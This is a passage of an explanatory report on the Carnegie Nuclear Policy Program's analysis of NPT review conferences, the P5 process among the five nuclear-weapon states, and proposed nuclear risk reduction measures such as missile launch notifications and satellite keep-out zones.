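# The Carnegie Nuclear Policy Program on NPT Review Conferences, the P5 Process and Nuclear Risk Reduction

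## The treaty, the five nuclear powers and the Carnegie program

The Nuclear Policy Program is a research group within the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Its scholars study how governments could make nuclear war less likely. Much of their work concerns the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They also write about practical steps that lower the chance of nuclear use, such as warning a rival before a missile test. They look for progress both in the treaty's own meetings and in narrower agreements among the United States, Russia and China.

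### The treaty's bargains

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 members. Its eleven articles, reproduced in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, rest on three bargains. On non-proliferation, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that its civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. On peaceful uses, all members keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment and know-how. On disarmament, Article VI commits each member "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarming.

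Most of the disputes start with Article VI. It calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date" but sets no deadline for disarmament and names no body to judge whether a government is negotiating in good faith. The duty also falls on all members, as the five nuclear powers pointed out in their first joint statement, in 2009. But many non-nuclear-weapon states, having given up the bomb, expect the five to disarm in exchange. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, made a similar argument in May 2026. She told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would honour non-proliferation while they themselves neglected disarmament (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

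The treaty is also very hard to change. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the category to five states. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but fall outside it. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board at the time. Because amendment is so difficult, members who want to update the bargain or complain about it do so at the review conferences.

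### How a review conference works

The treaty required one conference, five years after it took effect, and allowed a majority of members to call more at five-year intervals. It gives no guidance on what a conference should produce. *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026), a history written for the British think tank BASIC, shows that the custom of seeking a single final document developed through practice. Since 1995 members have expected that document both to review the past five years and to set out what states should do next.

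Preparatory meetings take place in the years between conferences. Each conference lasts about four weeks and opens with three to five days of general debate. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) explains that ministers and other senior officials use this debate to set out their governments' goals. Three main committees then do the detailed work, dividing disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses among them. Any text the committees agree on goes into the final document, but if they do not agree, the conference president has to write a compromise and find out, mostly in private, which governments would accept it.

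Members adopt the result by consensus, which in UN practice means that nobody formally objects, so a state can join a consensus while disliking much of the text. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that the conference's rules also allow a vote. Once the president has exhausted all efforts at consensus and waited another 48 hours, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance, provided that majority includes more than half of the states taking part in the conference.

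No review conference has ever used that rule to adopt a decision. Most governments, particularly the nuclear-weapon states, do not regard a final document as legally binding, so its value comes from their having accepted it. If a majority outvoted Russia or the United States on disarmament, the outvoted state could ignore the result. Governments therefore keep negotiating for consensus, which allows one determined delegation, from a nuclear power or not, to block agreement. Ebo and Prizeman note that in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, states that share an objection can "hide behind" the one delegation that voices it. The state blamed for a failed review conference may likewise not have been the only one that objected.

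### From agreement in 2010 to a third failure in 2026

Only four of the eleven review conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, have agreed a final document. The 2010 conference succeeded partly by separating its review of the past from its action plan. The president's review recorded disagreements and was not technically a consensus text. The members adopted the plan by consensus, and its 64 actions covered all three of the treaty's bargains. It remains the treaty's last substantive outcome document, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026) points out. The plan also called for a 2012 conference on a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but the organisers postponed that conference.

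The 2015 review conference ended without a document after the United States refused to accept a proposal for convening the Middle East conference. That dispute may not have been the only reason. None of the three main committees had reached agreement, and a consolidated draft appeared only on the last day. Hartwell and Spilman cite the view that so many delegations disliked the draft that it might have failed even if the Middle East dispute had been settled.

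The pandemic delayed the next conference from 2020 to 2022, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine and its forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Despite low expectations, the conference came close to consensus. Important non-nuclear states disliked the weak disarmament language but were ready to accept it. Russia then demanded changes to the passages on Zaporizhzhia late in the negotiations, and the conference ended without consensus. Members did agree to set up a working group on improving the review process.

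The eleventh conference met at UN headquarters in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, two months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. On the first day, the US delegation objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to leave more time for bargaining than earlier presidents had. On 6 May he circulated a 13-page draft, which the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) described as worded to avoid setting off arguments about current wars. By the last day, four revisions had cut the draft to eight pages and removed paragraphs on North Korea and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. One paragraph was still in square brackets, which mark unsettled text. It said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear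 weapons." *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the US delegation insisted on keeping language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected it and protested that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Viet concluded there was no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption, so no government had to block it in public. The next conference will meet in New York in 2031.

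Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees deadlock over a single regional issue in all three failures. The pattern is real, but it fits 2022 best. Viet said there were difficulties in more than one section of the 2026 draft. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an account from inside the conference, describes a text so diluted that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had stopped caring whether it passed. Because the president never asked for a decision, nobody knows who else would have objected. The Iran dispute was enough to block the document, but it might have failed even without that dispute.

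### The P5 process

The five nuclear-weapon states also meet on their own. In February 2008 the British defence secretary, Des Browne, offered to host a technical conference where the five countries' nuclear laboratories would work on how to verify that a state had dismantled its warheads. By the first meeting, in London in September 2009, most participants were policy officials and the agenda had spread to doctrine, transparency and nuclear accidents. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a European Leadership Network study that drew on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, links the timing to the treaty's review conferences. The 2005 conference had failed, and the five wanted to show before the 2010 conference that they took their treaty obligations seriously.

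The NPT makes no provision for these talks. One of the five acts as coordinator, or chair, usually for about a year. The coordinator hosts any formal conference and convenes smaller meetings, typically of senior officials on the margins of UN or NPT sessions and of ambassadors in Geneva. France hosted in 2011, the United States in 2012, Russia in 2013, China in 2014 and Britain in 2015. The rotation depends on goodwill. After a 2016 meeting in Washington, relations among the five had worsened so much that neither France in 2017 nor Russia in 2018 held a formal conference, though officials kept meeting at lower levels until China revived the process. Russia handed the chair to China in 2024, Britain took over in September 2025, and France is due to follow in the summer of 2026.

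The P5 process produces mostly talk, by design. The five have compiled a shared glossary of nuclear terms, briefed one another on their doctrines and issued joint statements. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the most recent statement was issued in 2022 and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In a preface to Hoell and Persbo's study, Browne called the group "a cartel" because he was disappointed by the lack of progress on disarmament. Hoell and Persbo are kinder, noting that the five had begun to brief groups of non-nuclear-weapon states that asked, and that critics who called the talks secretive had overlooked this.

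### What counts as risk reduction

Risk reduction covers steps that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting the number of weapons. The main danger it addresses is that a government mistakes an exercise, a test launch or a computer fault for an attack, or cannot reach its opponent in time to check.

Channels, which include hotlines between leaders, contacts between armed forces and permanent message centres, deal with the second half of that problem. Notifications deal with the first half. If a state announces a missile launch in advance, the officers who see it on their radar already have an innocent explanation to check it against. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), American officials showed the P5 round the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center during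 their 2012 conference. At the time, the centre handled messages under New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces that has since expired. It also handled them under two politically binding agreements, which states promise to follow without taking on a treaty obligation. These were the Hague Code of Conduct, which covers ballistic missile and space launches, and the Vienna Document, which covers conventional forces and exercises in Europe. The same staff could handle all three, so the lack of a treaty is not by itself a practical obstacle to exchanging notifications.

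Declarations are public statements about when a state would or would not use nuclear weapons, such as a promise never to use them first or an assurance not to use them against states that have none. They are quick to make but hard to test. Anyone with the right sensors can compare a launch notification with the launch, but only a war would really test a no-first-use promise.

Limits on behaviour go further, because a state gives up something it could otherwise do. Moratoriums on nuclear test explosions are a familiar example, and a pledge not to interfere with another country's early-warning satellites would be another. The P5 said in 2012 that test moratoriums were no substitute for legal obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

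Risk reduction measures do not require the removal of any warheads, so many non-nuclear-weapon states worry that they will replace disarmament. The drafts of the 2026 conference document supported this concern. According to the United Nations' comparison of the first and last versions, the last version dropped or weakened references to no first use, a successor to New START and the expansion of arsenals, while it expanded the passages on crisis communications, military-to-military contacts and voluntary measures against miscalculation. A defender could answer that these were the steps the nuclear powers might actually take, but they failed along with the rest of the document.

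### The Carnegie program

The program aims to reduce "the risk of nuclear catastrophe" through concrete and pragmatic policies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Policy*. Its co-directors are James Acton and Toby Dalton, who specializes in non-proliferation and nuclear energy. Three of its five projects are most relevant to the treaty and to risk reduction: Future of Arms Control, Renovating the Nuclear Order, and Entanglement, a term for the growing overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. The other two cover responsible nuclear energy and the links between climate change and nuclear weapons. The program's experts include Jamie Kwong, Ankit Panda, George Perkovich, Tong Zhao and Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START.

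The program publishes a newsletter, *Proliferation News*, which it describes as biweekly. It also runs the Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference, which has brought together officials, researchers, journalists and students for more than 30 years. The conference meets at irregular intervals. It met online in 2021 and in Washington in October 2022, according to Russia Matters' *2022 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2022), and did not meet again until April 2025. The program's July 2026 event, the New Voices Conference, was a separate meeting for students and people early in their careers.

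Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, as the Carnegie Endowment's *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* (2024) states. Acton, Dalton and their colleagues express their own views and can disagree with one another in print.

The Carnegie Endowment is sometimes confused with the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate grant-making foundation that also funds work on nuclear issues. Andrew Carnegie founded both. The Corporation's president, Louise Richardson, gave a keynote at the Endowment's 2025 conference as an outside guest. In joint work, "Carnegie" could mean either institution, so the name needs checking each time. For example, Russia Matters' *Nuclear Threats and the Limits of International Law* (2026) shows that a 2026 series of papers on nuclear threats and international law comes from the Endowment's program, the Nautilus Institute and the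 Asia-Pacific Leadership Network.

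## The case for working through the treaty and the five powers

Two of the program's scholars, Jamie Kwong and Tong Zhao, have argued that the treaty's forums can make nuclear war less likely. Kwong has written about the review conference, where the five nuclear powers meet with 186 other governments, and Zhao about the P5 process, where the five can discuss their forces privately. Both made their proposals before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the proposals can now be considered in light of several years of later events.

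### Kwong's plan for the review conference

In January 2022 the pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the tenth review conference again, to August. Kwong (2022), in *Rescuing a Fraying Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, saw the delay as an opportunity, because a conference in January would have been acrimonious. Kwong cited troubles including North Korea's growing arsenal, the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and a new arms race among China, Russia and the United States, but thought the main problem was that members disagreed about priorities. Non-nuclear-weapon states wanted progress on disarmament, and the five powers answered that the security environment ruled out much of it. Kwong argued that governments will not be able to cooperate on specific measures to strengthen the treaty if they cannot agree on what matters most.

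Kwong did not expect anyone to settle that disagreement within eight years, let alone eight months, and looked for ways to keep it from wrecking the conference. One concerned the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and took effect in 2021. Its members see it as contributing to the NPT's disarmament goal, while the five powers and many of their allies call it unrealistic and disruptive. Kwong backed wording from outside experts for the final document, which would note the ban treaty's entry into force and reaffirm that the NPT remained central. If governments agreed on that wording before August, they could avoid arguing about it in New York.

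Risk reduction was the larger part of the plan. Kwong wanted the five to name the mechanisms they would pursue, such as joint early-warning centres or keep-out zones, preferably with dates. Dates would let other members check at the next conference whether the five had delivered, which would be hard to do with a general promise to reduce risk. Kwong also wanted the five to say plainly that risk reduction was an interim measure that would advance their disarmament obligations without replacing them.

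Kwong also asked the treaty's other members to expect no more than the five could feasibly do in eight months, and to commit to work of their own in the next review cycle. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Germany and Canada, could help carry out the risk reduction package it had already proposed. Countries allied with a nuclear power could limit the role of nuclear weapons in their own defence.

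Only part of this diagnosis proved correct at the August conference. The quarrel over priorities was real, but the document failed because of Russia's objections over Zaporizhzhia. Kwong's plan offered no way to deal with a nuclear-weapon state that invaded a neighbour and then objected to how the conference described the results.

### Zhao's agenda for the five

Zhao (2020) argued in *Nuclear Powers Must Lead on Arms Control*, a newspaper article published that March, that the five powers were under-using the P5 process. Their bilateral talks on strategic weapons were largely dysfunctional and no other multilateral arms control dialogue existed, so in Zhao's view the P5 process was the only forum left for discussing the arms race.

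Zhao also challenged the usual defence of slow disarmament, that all countries must first improve international security. He argued that nuclear weapons themselves make security worse. In 2017 the United States deployed the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea, and China feared that the system would weaken its own ability to retaliate against an American attack. This led to the worst crisis between Beijing and Seoul in decades. China's worry about its nuclear balance with the United States had damaged its relations with a country that has no nuclear weapons. Zhao concluded that the five powers should reduce the role of nuclear weapons while they worked to improve security in other ways.

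He proposed that they begin with the law of armed conflict, which requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to use force only where a military purpose requires it. A government that applied those rules strictly to its nuclear plans would have fewer permissible targets, and so a weaker case for a large arsenal.

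The next item was fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs need. At a meeting in London, the five had just committed to advancing the goal of ending its production worldwide. Zhao wanted them to go first by declaring a joint moratorium on production, which would limit how far each could expand its arsenal. Britain, France, Russia and the United States had already announced their own halts, so China would have made the main new commitment. The moratorium would also not have affected existing stocks.

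North Korea was the third subject. Zhao thought the P5 meetings were less formal and less political than the UN Security Council, and so would suit discussions of how to keep up pressure on Pyongyang, what a denuclearization roadmap should contain and how to reward cooperation. That idea looks less realistic now, since Russia pushed to delete text on North Korea's weapons programme at the 2026 review conference, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

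In *What the Five Nuclear Weapon States Can Do to Contain Nuclear Risks* (May 2020), Zhao singled out two dangers, an arms race and nuclear use arising from a conventional war. He said the five should work together to prevent their nuclear policy communities from "decoupling", agree on principles for joint risk reduction, address concerns about future military balances, and elevate and deepen their existing dialogues. He acknowledged that their wariness of one another limited what they could do.

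Zhao gives that obstacle more weight in his later writing. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction in an Era of Great Power Rivalry*, which grew out of remarks at an event for the 70th anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, he traces the rivalry among major powers to "increasingly irreconcilable differences over basic values and norms." If he is right, better dialogue can clear up misunderstandings, but much of the rivalry will remain.

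### What the five promised in 2021 and 2022

The five powers produced two joint texts on nuclear risk within a month of each other, shortly before the war in Ukraine. The first was the United Nations' *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), a working paper they submitted on 7 December for the coming review conference. In it they set out three aims: to build confidence through dialogue, to make their policies clearer to one another, and to have effective tools for preventing and managing crises.

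Much of the paper describes things that already existed, including hotlines, missile launch notifications, the glossary and the talks on doctrine. The five also committed to continue a working group on doctrines and risk reduction after the conference, where military and diplomatic experts would "share ideas and best practices" and "explore opportunities for practical measures." They promised no new channel or notification and set no dates. The paper was most specific on crisis communication. Kwong welcomed it but judged it short on concrete commitments and actions.

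The five also conceded that some deterrence strategies depend on ambiguity, which keeps an opponent unsure of what a government would do. This limits what talks on doctrine can achieve, because a government that deliberately keeps its threshold for nuclear use vague will not clarify it for a rival.

The second text came on 3 January 2022, when the leaders of all five affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the sentence in the 1980s, but the five had never before affirmed it together (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, 2022). Russia initiated the statement, according to PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022). Thomas Countryman, a former American assistant secretary of state, calls the statement historic in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025), but recalls that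 each of the five insisted on extra text that diluted the original sentence.

The full text, which the UK government published as the *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, shows that the leaders conceded little. They repeated their Article VI obligation, which already bound them. Each state said it intended to strengthen its own safeguards against unauthorized or unintended use. The leaders reaffirmed that none of their weapons were aimed at one another or at any other state, but outsiders cannot check this and a missile crew can quickly change it. They also said that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war."

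That last clause leaves room for the first use of nuclear weapons. A government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten to start one to deter an attack. Less than eight weeks after the statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats. Moscow could describe those threats as deterrence, and the wording gives other governments no agreed way to prove otherwise.

The statement has since been of modest use as common ground. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2024) reported that China's delegation at the UN named the statement as the basis for further P5 dialogue when China took over as coordinator in September 2024.

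### China's no-first-use proposal

A no-first-use pledge would close the gap in the 2022 statement, at least on paper. China made such a pledge in 1964. In July 2024 it proposed that the five negotiate a treaty or issue a political statement promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. It supplied draft elements for either option, which UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that China is the only one of the five with an unconditional pledge.

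The other four have reasons for doubt. The European Leadership Network's *Cloudbusting* (2024) notes that China's nuclear build-up has raised questions about whether its policy still fits its forces. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* cites intelligence that China is developing the components of a launch-on-warning posture for its missile silos. Under such a posture, a country fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Beijing could call that retaliation, but if the sensors were wrong, China would have used nuclear weapons first. Countryman adds that China circulated its paper without discussing it substantively with the others.

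The other difficulty is that some countries that rely on American protection want Washington to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war. In his March 2020 article, Zhao gave those allies the "homework" of adjusting their defence strategies until their security no longer depended on that option. He thought all the nuclear powers could adopt no first use only after that. The proposal would take much longer than a joint statement, because allies would have to change their defence plans, and perhaps their forces, before Washington could sign without alarming them.

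### The P5 process since February 2022

The war in Ukraine lowered the rank of officials at P5 meetings, which undersecretaries and deputy foreign ministers last attended in December 2021. Countryman reports that over the next three years the five met less often, sent officials two levels lower, and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction.

Those meetings still had some value. When the five met in Dubai in February 2023, each delegation included diplomats, defence officials and military officers. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (2023) presents this as a sign of seriousness. Countryman describes the meetings of this period as the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Some participants told him that their discussions were often more substantive than those among their superiors.

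Outsiders have little evidence to check that against, because the five publish so little. On 4 December 2024 China convened an expert meeting on nuclear doctrines, again in Dubai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an account of only a few sentences, *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024), in which it reported a "candid discussion" and general agreement that it was timely.

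Before Britain took the chair in September 2025, Countryman urged it to be much more ambitious. He wanted nine or ten meetings a year, no government able to veto a topic, less effort on communiqués, and senior officials attending again by the final session. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026) documents two meetings under the British chair by December 2025. In *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, the UK government told the UN General Assembly that it had taken the role seriously and used its meetings to promote practical measures.

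In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Countryman wrote that neither China nor Britain had shown enough ambition, and that the consultations of recent years had "virtually no visible accomplishments." The chair was only partly to blame, because the group works by consensus and no chair could have repaired relations between Russia and the West or between China and the United States.

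The process may also give governments an excuse to avoid harder talks. King's College London's *The P5 Process* (2020), which Kwong helped prepare, recorded this worry two years before the war. Countryman says China now presents its participation in the P5 process as an adequate substitute for direct security talks with Washington. American officials have used the process similarly. In March 2026, when members of Congress asked whether the administration had sought direct talks with Russia or China, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno answered only that it planned to engage through the P5.

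At the 2026 review conference, the five powers acted together to weaken the disarmament text, though Kwong had hoped they would use a review conference to make specific pledges. Chatham House reports that they forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, along with milder requests for transparency and accountability. When the conference president asked for at least a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

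Chatham House nevertheless calls the P5 process a crucial route to modest measures on doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication. It also cites the 1985 review conference as a precedent. Nuclear arsenals were then close to their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under international inspection, yet the United States and the Soviet Union set their differences aside and helped the conference reach consensus. Agreement is therefore possible even when tension is high. But both superpowers wanted the 1985 conference to succeed, and there is little sign that the five share that wish in 2026.

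### Does risk reduction divert from disarmament?

Non-nuclear-weapon states have good reason to worry that risk reduction will replace disarmament. *Getting P5 strategic risk reduction right* (Meier and Hoell, 2020) points out that the five regard such measures as genuine progress towards their Article VI obligations. On that view, a government could earn credit for a hotline without dismantling any weapons. Safer arsenals are also easier to keep, because fewer accidents and scares mean less pressure to give them up. The five powers' United Nations working paper supports this argument, as it describes the safety and security of nuclear weapons as "essential to sustaining a credible and effective deterrent."

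The same paper called a more secure environment "a collective responsibility" and said that non-nuclear-weapon states should contribute to risk reduction. A critic could reply that these states have already contributed by renouncing nuclear weapons. Risk reduction also has a drawback in negotiations, because the five powers can offer supportive language on crisis communications in return for weaker language on cuts. The 2026 drafts changed in much this way.

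The critics also support risk reduction, but they use the term for a different programme. In the United Nations' *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), seventeen states, among them Austria, Mexico, Nigeria and Kazakhstan, called risk reduction vital pending the elimination of nuclear weapons. Their list of measures starts with cuts in deployed, reserve and surplus weapons, or at least a freeze. It also includes lower alert levels, no first use and regular public reports on warhead numbers. The states added that supporting such steps "does not imply support for any possession or use of nuclear weapons."

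America's allies are divided too. According to Meier and Hoell, Germany wanted the five to do more, while Poland and other Central and Eastern European members of NATO feared that their nuclear allies might go too far and weaken deterrence. A pledge that reassured Austria could therefore alarm these members.

Kwong acknowledged the objection, asking whether risk reduction would make a difference if the five went on modernising and enlarging their arsenals. Kwong replied that the five had to prove the suspicion wrong by saying that risk reduction would not replace disarmament and by backing this up with specific measures that had set dates. This reply sets a condition for trusting the five and does not defend what they were already doing. A European Leadership Network commentary in early 2022 set a similar test, warning that many more governments would side with the critics if the five had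 not carried out concrete measures within the next review cycle. That cycle ended in May 2026, two months after Countryman's bleak verdict on the P5 process.

By April 2025, all five powers had expanded the strategic and military role of their nuclear weapons, according to the European Leadership Network's *Turning down the heat* (2025). France has since announced an expansion of its nuclear programme.

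This growth makes it hard to believe the part of Kwong's reply that says such measures lead to disarmament. The other part still holds, because a working hotline can stop a misunderstanding whatever the size of the arsenals, and it may matter more when they are larger. The 2020 King's College London report included the idea of a joint statement by the five that they would not increase their arsenals, which might have kept risk reduction connected to disarmament. The statement would have persuaded others because it would have limited the five. But it would also have fixed China's arsenal far below those of Russia and the United States, so Beijing had little reason to agree.

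### How Panda and Menton read the 2026 failure

After the conference in New York collapsed, two of the program's experts published assessments within a day of each other. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda judged the treaty "not broken, but bent." He thought the failure to reach consensus should surprise nobody, given the wars in Ukraine and Iran and the rivalry among the great powers. He was more worried that this was the third failure in a row, which he saw as part of a longer process of fragmentation and blamed mainly on discord among Russia, the United States and China. He was somewhat reassured that members still treat the treaty as the essential support of the global nuclear order, 16 years after their last consensus document.

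Jane Darby Menton, who directs the Carnegie nuclear policy conference, is less sure of that attachment in *Europe Should Not Let Nuclear Nonproliferation Die* (2026). She writes that many states now view the treaty as "a kind of historical artefact." She warns against blaming everything on the Iran dispute, because the deeper grievances would remain even if it were resolved. Disarmament is going backwards, all five nuclear-weapon states are modernising or expanding their arsenals, and members have made little progress on the Middle East resolution that helped secure the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995.

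Both could be right about different governments. Chatham House observed that many non-nuclear-weapon states stayed engaged in New York, resisting weaker disarmament language and opposing any return to nuclear testing. This supports Panda's view, but speaking up at a conference requires little of a government, and it does not show how long these states will accept the bargain if the five powers keep ignoring them.

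Menton also argues that review conferences are the wrong place to settle a nuclear crisis, and that this one was never going to resolve the dispute with Iran. A failed conference does not rule out a later diplomatic solution, which the IAEA would almost certainly help to verify. She suggests that European officials look for other ways to reduce nuclear risk as they rethink their own security, while keeping to the principle that all kinds of states share the task of preventing nuclear war.

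## The case for specific agreements among Washington, Moscow and Beijing

Menton advises looking beyond the review conference for ways to reduce nuclear risk, and three scholars at the program had already tried this. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) proposed five steps that the United States, Russia and China could take without waiting for a treaty. They revised these after hearing from officials and experts, and a year later published nine proposals in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021).

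Six of the nine proposals are near-term and politically binding. Russia and the United States would exchange figures on their sea-launched missiles, let each other inspect empty warhead stores, and agree on ways to show what American missile defence sites in Europe can do. China and the United States would stop producing fissile material for weapons. All three countries would warn one another of launches and keep their satellites away from one another's high-altitude ones. The other three proposals are longer-term treaties: a ban on missile defences in space, equal limits on missile launchers and bombers, and a US-Russian cap on all warheads.

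Acton and colleagues wanted Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, but feared that the talks would collapse if diplomats also had to settle missile defence, shorter-range weapons and China's build-up. Separate political agreements would address those issues outside the treaty, and the US Senate would not have to ratify them. But a government can easily drop a political commitment, so the approach suits measures that each government would want to keep in its own interest.

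### Advance notice of launches

In January 1995 the Russian military mistook a research rocket launched off the Norwegian coast for an American nuclear missile. It feared that a single missile aimed at command posts might open a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes. He activated his "nuclear briefcase" and told missile forces to prepare before the military worked out that the rocket was harmless. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

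Acton and colleagues think a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis, when officers already half expect an attack. In 2021 only Russia and the United States could detect incoming missiles and fire their own before being hit. China was acquiring the same ability, so a false alarm could soon arise between Beijing and Washington too.

Russia already has separate launch notification agreements with the United States and China. The proposed agreement would include all three countries and cover more kinds of launch.

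| | US–Russia (1988) | China–Russia (2009) | Proposed three-way agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-launched ballistic missile | Range of 5,500 km | Range of 2,000 km | Flight over 500 km long or 500 km high |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | Range of 600 km | Range of 2,000 km | Same |
| Air-launched ballistic missile | Not covered | Range of 2,000 km | Same |
| Boost-glide missile | Not covered | Not covered | Flight over 500 km long or faster than 2 km per second |
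| Missile defence test | Not covered | Not covered | Covered above similar thresholds |
| Direction of launch | Any | Towards the other country | Any |
| Report after the launch | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2020 paper identified three gaps in these arrangements. China and the United States had not agreed to give each other any notice. No agreement covered boost-glide missiles, which are easier to mistake for an attack than ballistic missiles because they manoeuvre after their rockets burn out instead of following a predictable path. The range thresholds were also too high, so a shorter-range test near an opponent's coast could cause alarm without requiring a warning. The 2021 report added missile defence tests and sub-orbital rockets, the type of rocket that had alarmed Russia in 1995.

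Each government would send its notice at least 24 hours before the launch window opened, and the window could last up to seven days. The notice would give the type of launch, the number of missiles, whether they would fly from land, sea or air, the launch area and the planned impact area. Within 48 hours of the launch, the government would report how many missiles it had fired and when.

Suppose that China and the United States are in a stand-off over Taiwan, and an American submarine in the Pacific fires one unarmed missile at a target area 3,000 kilometres away, a flight of about 15 minutes. The existing agreements require Washington to warn Moscow before the launch, but not Beijing. Chinese officers detect a launch, know of no test, and have a few minutes to tell their leaders what it is. If they order missile crews to get ready, American satellites may detect the preparations, and Washington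 then has to decide whether China is about to attack.

Under the proposal, Beijing would have known at least a day earlier that the United States planned to fire one missile from that part of the Pacific towards a stated area. The officers could compare the launch with the notice, and would still raise the alarm if they saw a second missile or a path towards the Chinese coast. The comparison would be rough, because the launch window can last a week and the notifying state chooses the size of the impact area. A government could also announce a test to disguise an attack, and even a single missile can cause alarm, as it did in Russia in 1995. In such a case, a notice would reduce suspicion but not remove it.

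Russia and the United States can use their existing risk reduction centres to exchange these notices, but China and the United States would have to create a channel. Acton and colleagues thought ordinary diplomatic channels could carry the notices, but preferred a dedicated system that the two governments could also use for later agreements. The Norwegian case supports that preference, because a notice helps only if the office that receives it passes it on to the people watching for missiles.

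### The objections to giving notice

China is likely to worry most about spying, because the United States can send ships and aircraft to watch a test that China announces. China can avoid giving notice even to Russia by firing in another direction or invoking an exemption for "special cases". It also tests mostly over its own land, so it has no need to warn ships.

Acton and colleagues reply that a notice would add little to what rivals can already see. Early-warning satellites can watch for launches continuously, and imaging satellites will probably spot the preparations. Safety warnings usually precede tests over the ocean, and aircraft could not get close to a test over land without entering another country's airspace. This argument is mostly convincing, but imaging satellites pass over a site only occasionally, and a day's warning would help an intelligence agency decide where to point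 them.

Beijing may also fear that accepting one measure would bring pressure to accept more, while American critics may dismiss launch notices because they don't limit Chinese weapons. Each government should instead consider whether the agreement alone would make its country safer. After signing, Washington could still ask for more, and Beijing could still refuse.

Acton and colleagues cite China's advance announcements of missile tests during the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis as a precedent. But China wanted others to notice those launches, so the announcements are weak evidence that it would announce tests it would rather keep quiet.

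The agreement is useful only because the three countries can detect one another's launches, or soon will be able to. The same sensors would reveal an unannounced launch, so verification is not a problem.

### Keep-out zones around satellites

The 2021 report added a measure to protect the satellites that detect missile launches and carry orders to nuclear forces. Many of them are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. Many also serve conventional forces, an example of entanglement. An opponent might attack one to win a conventional battle, and the victim might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Even a routine move that brought one country's satellite close to another's could look like the start of an attack.

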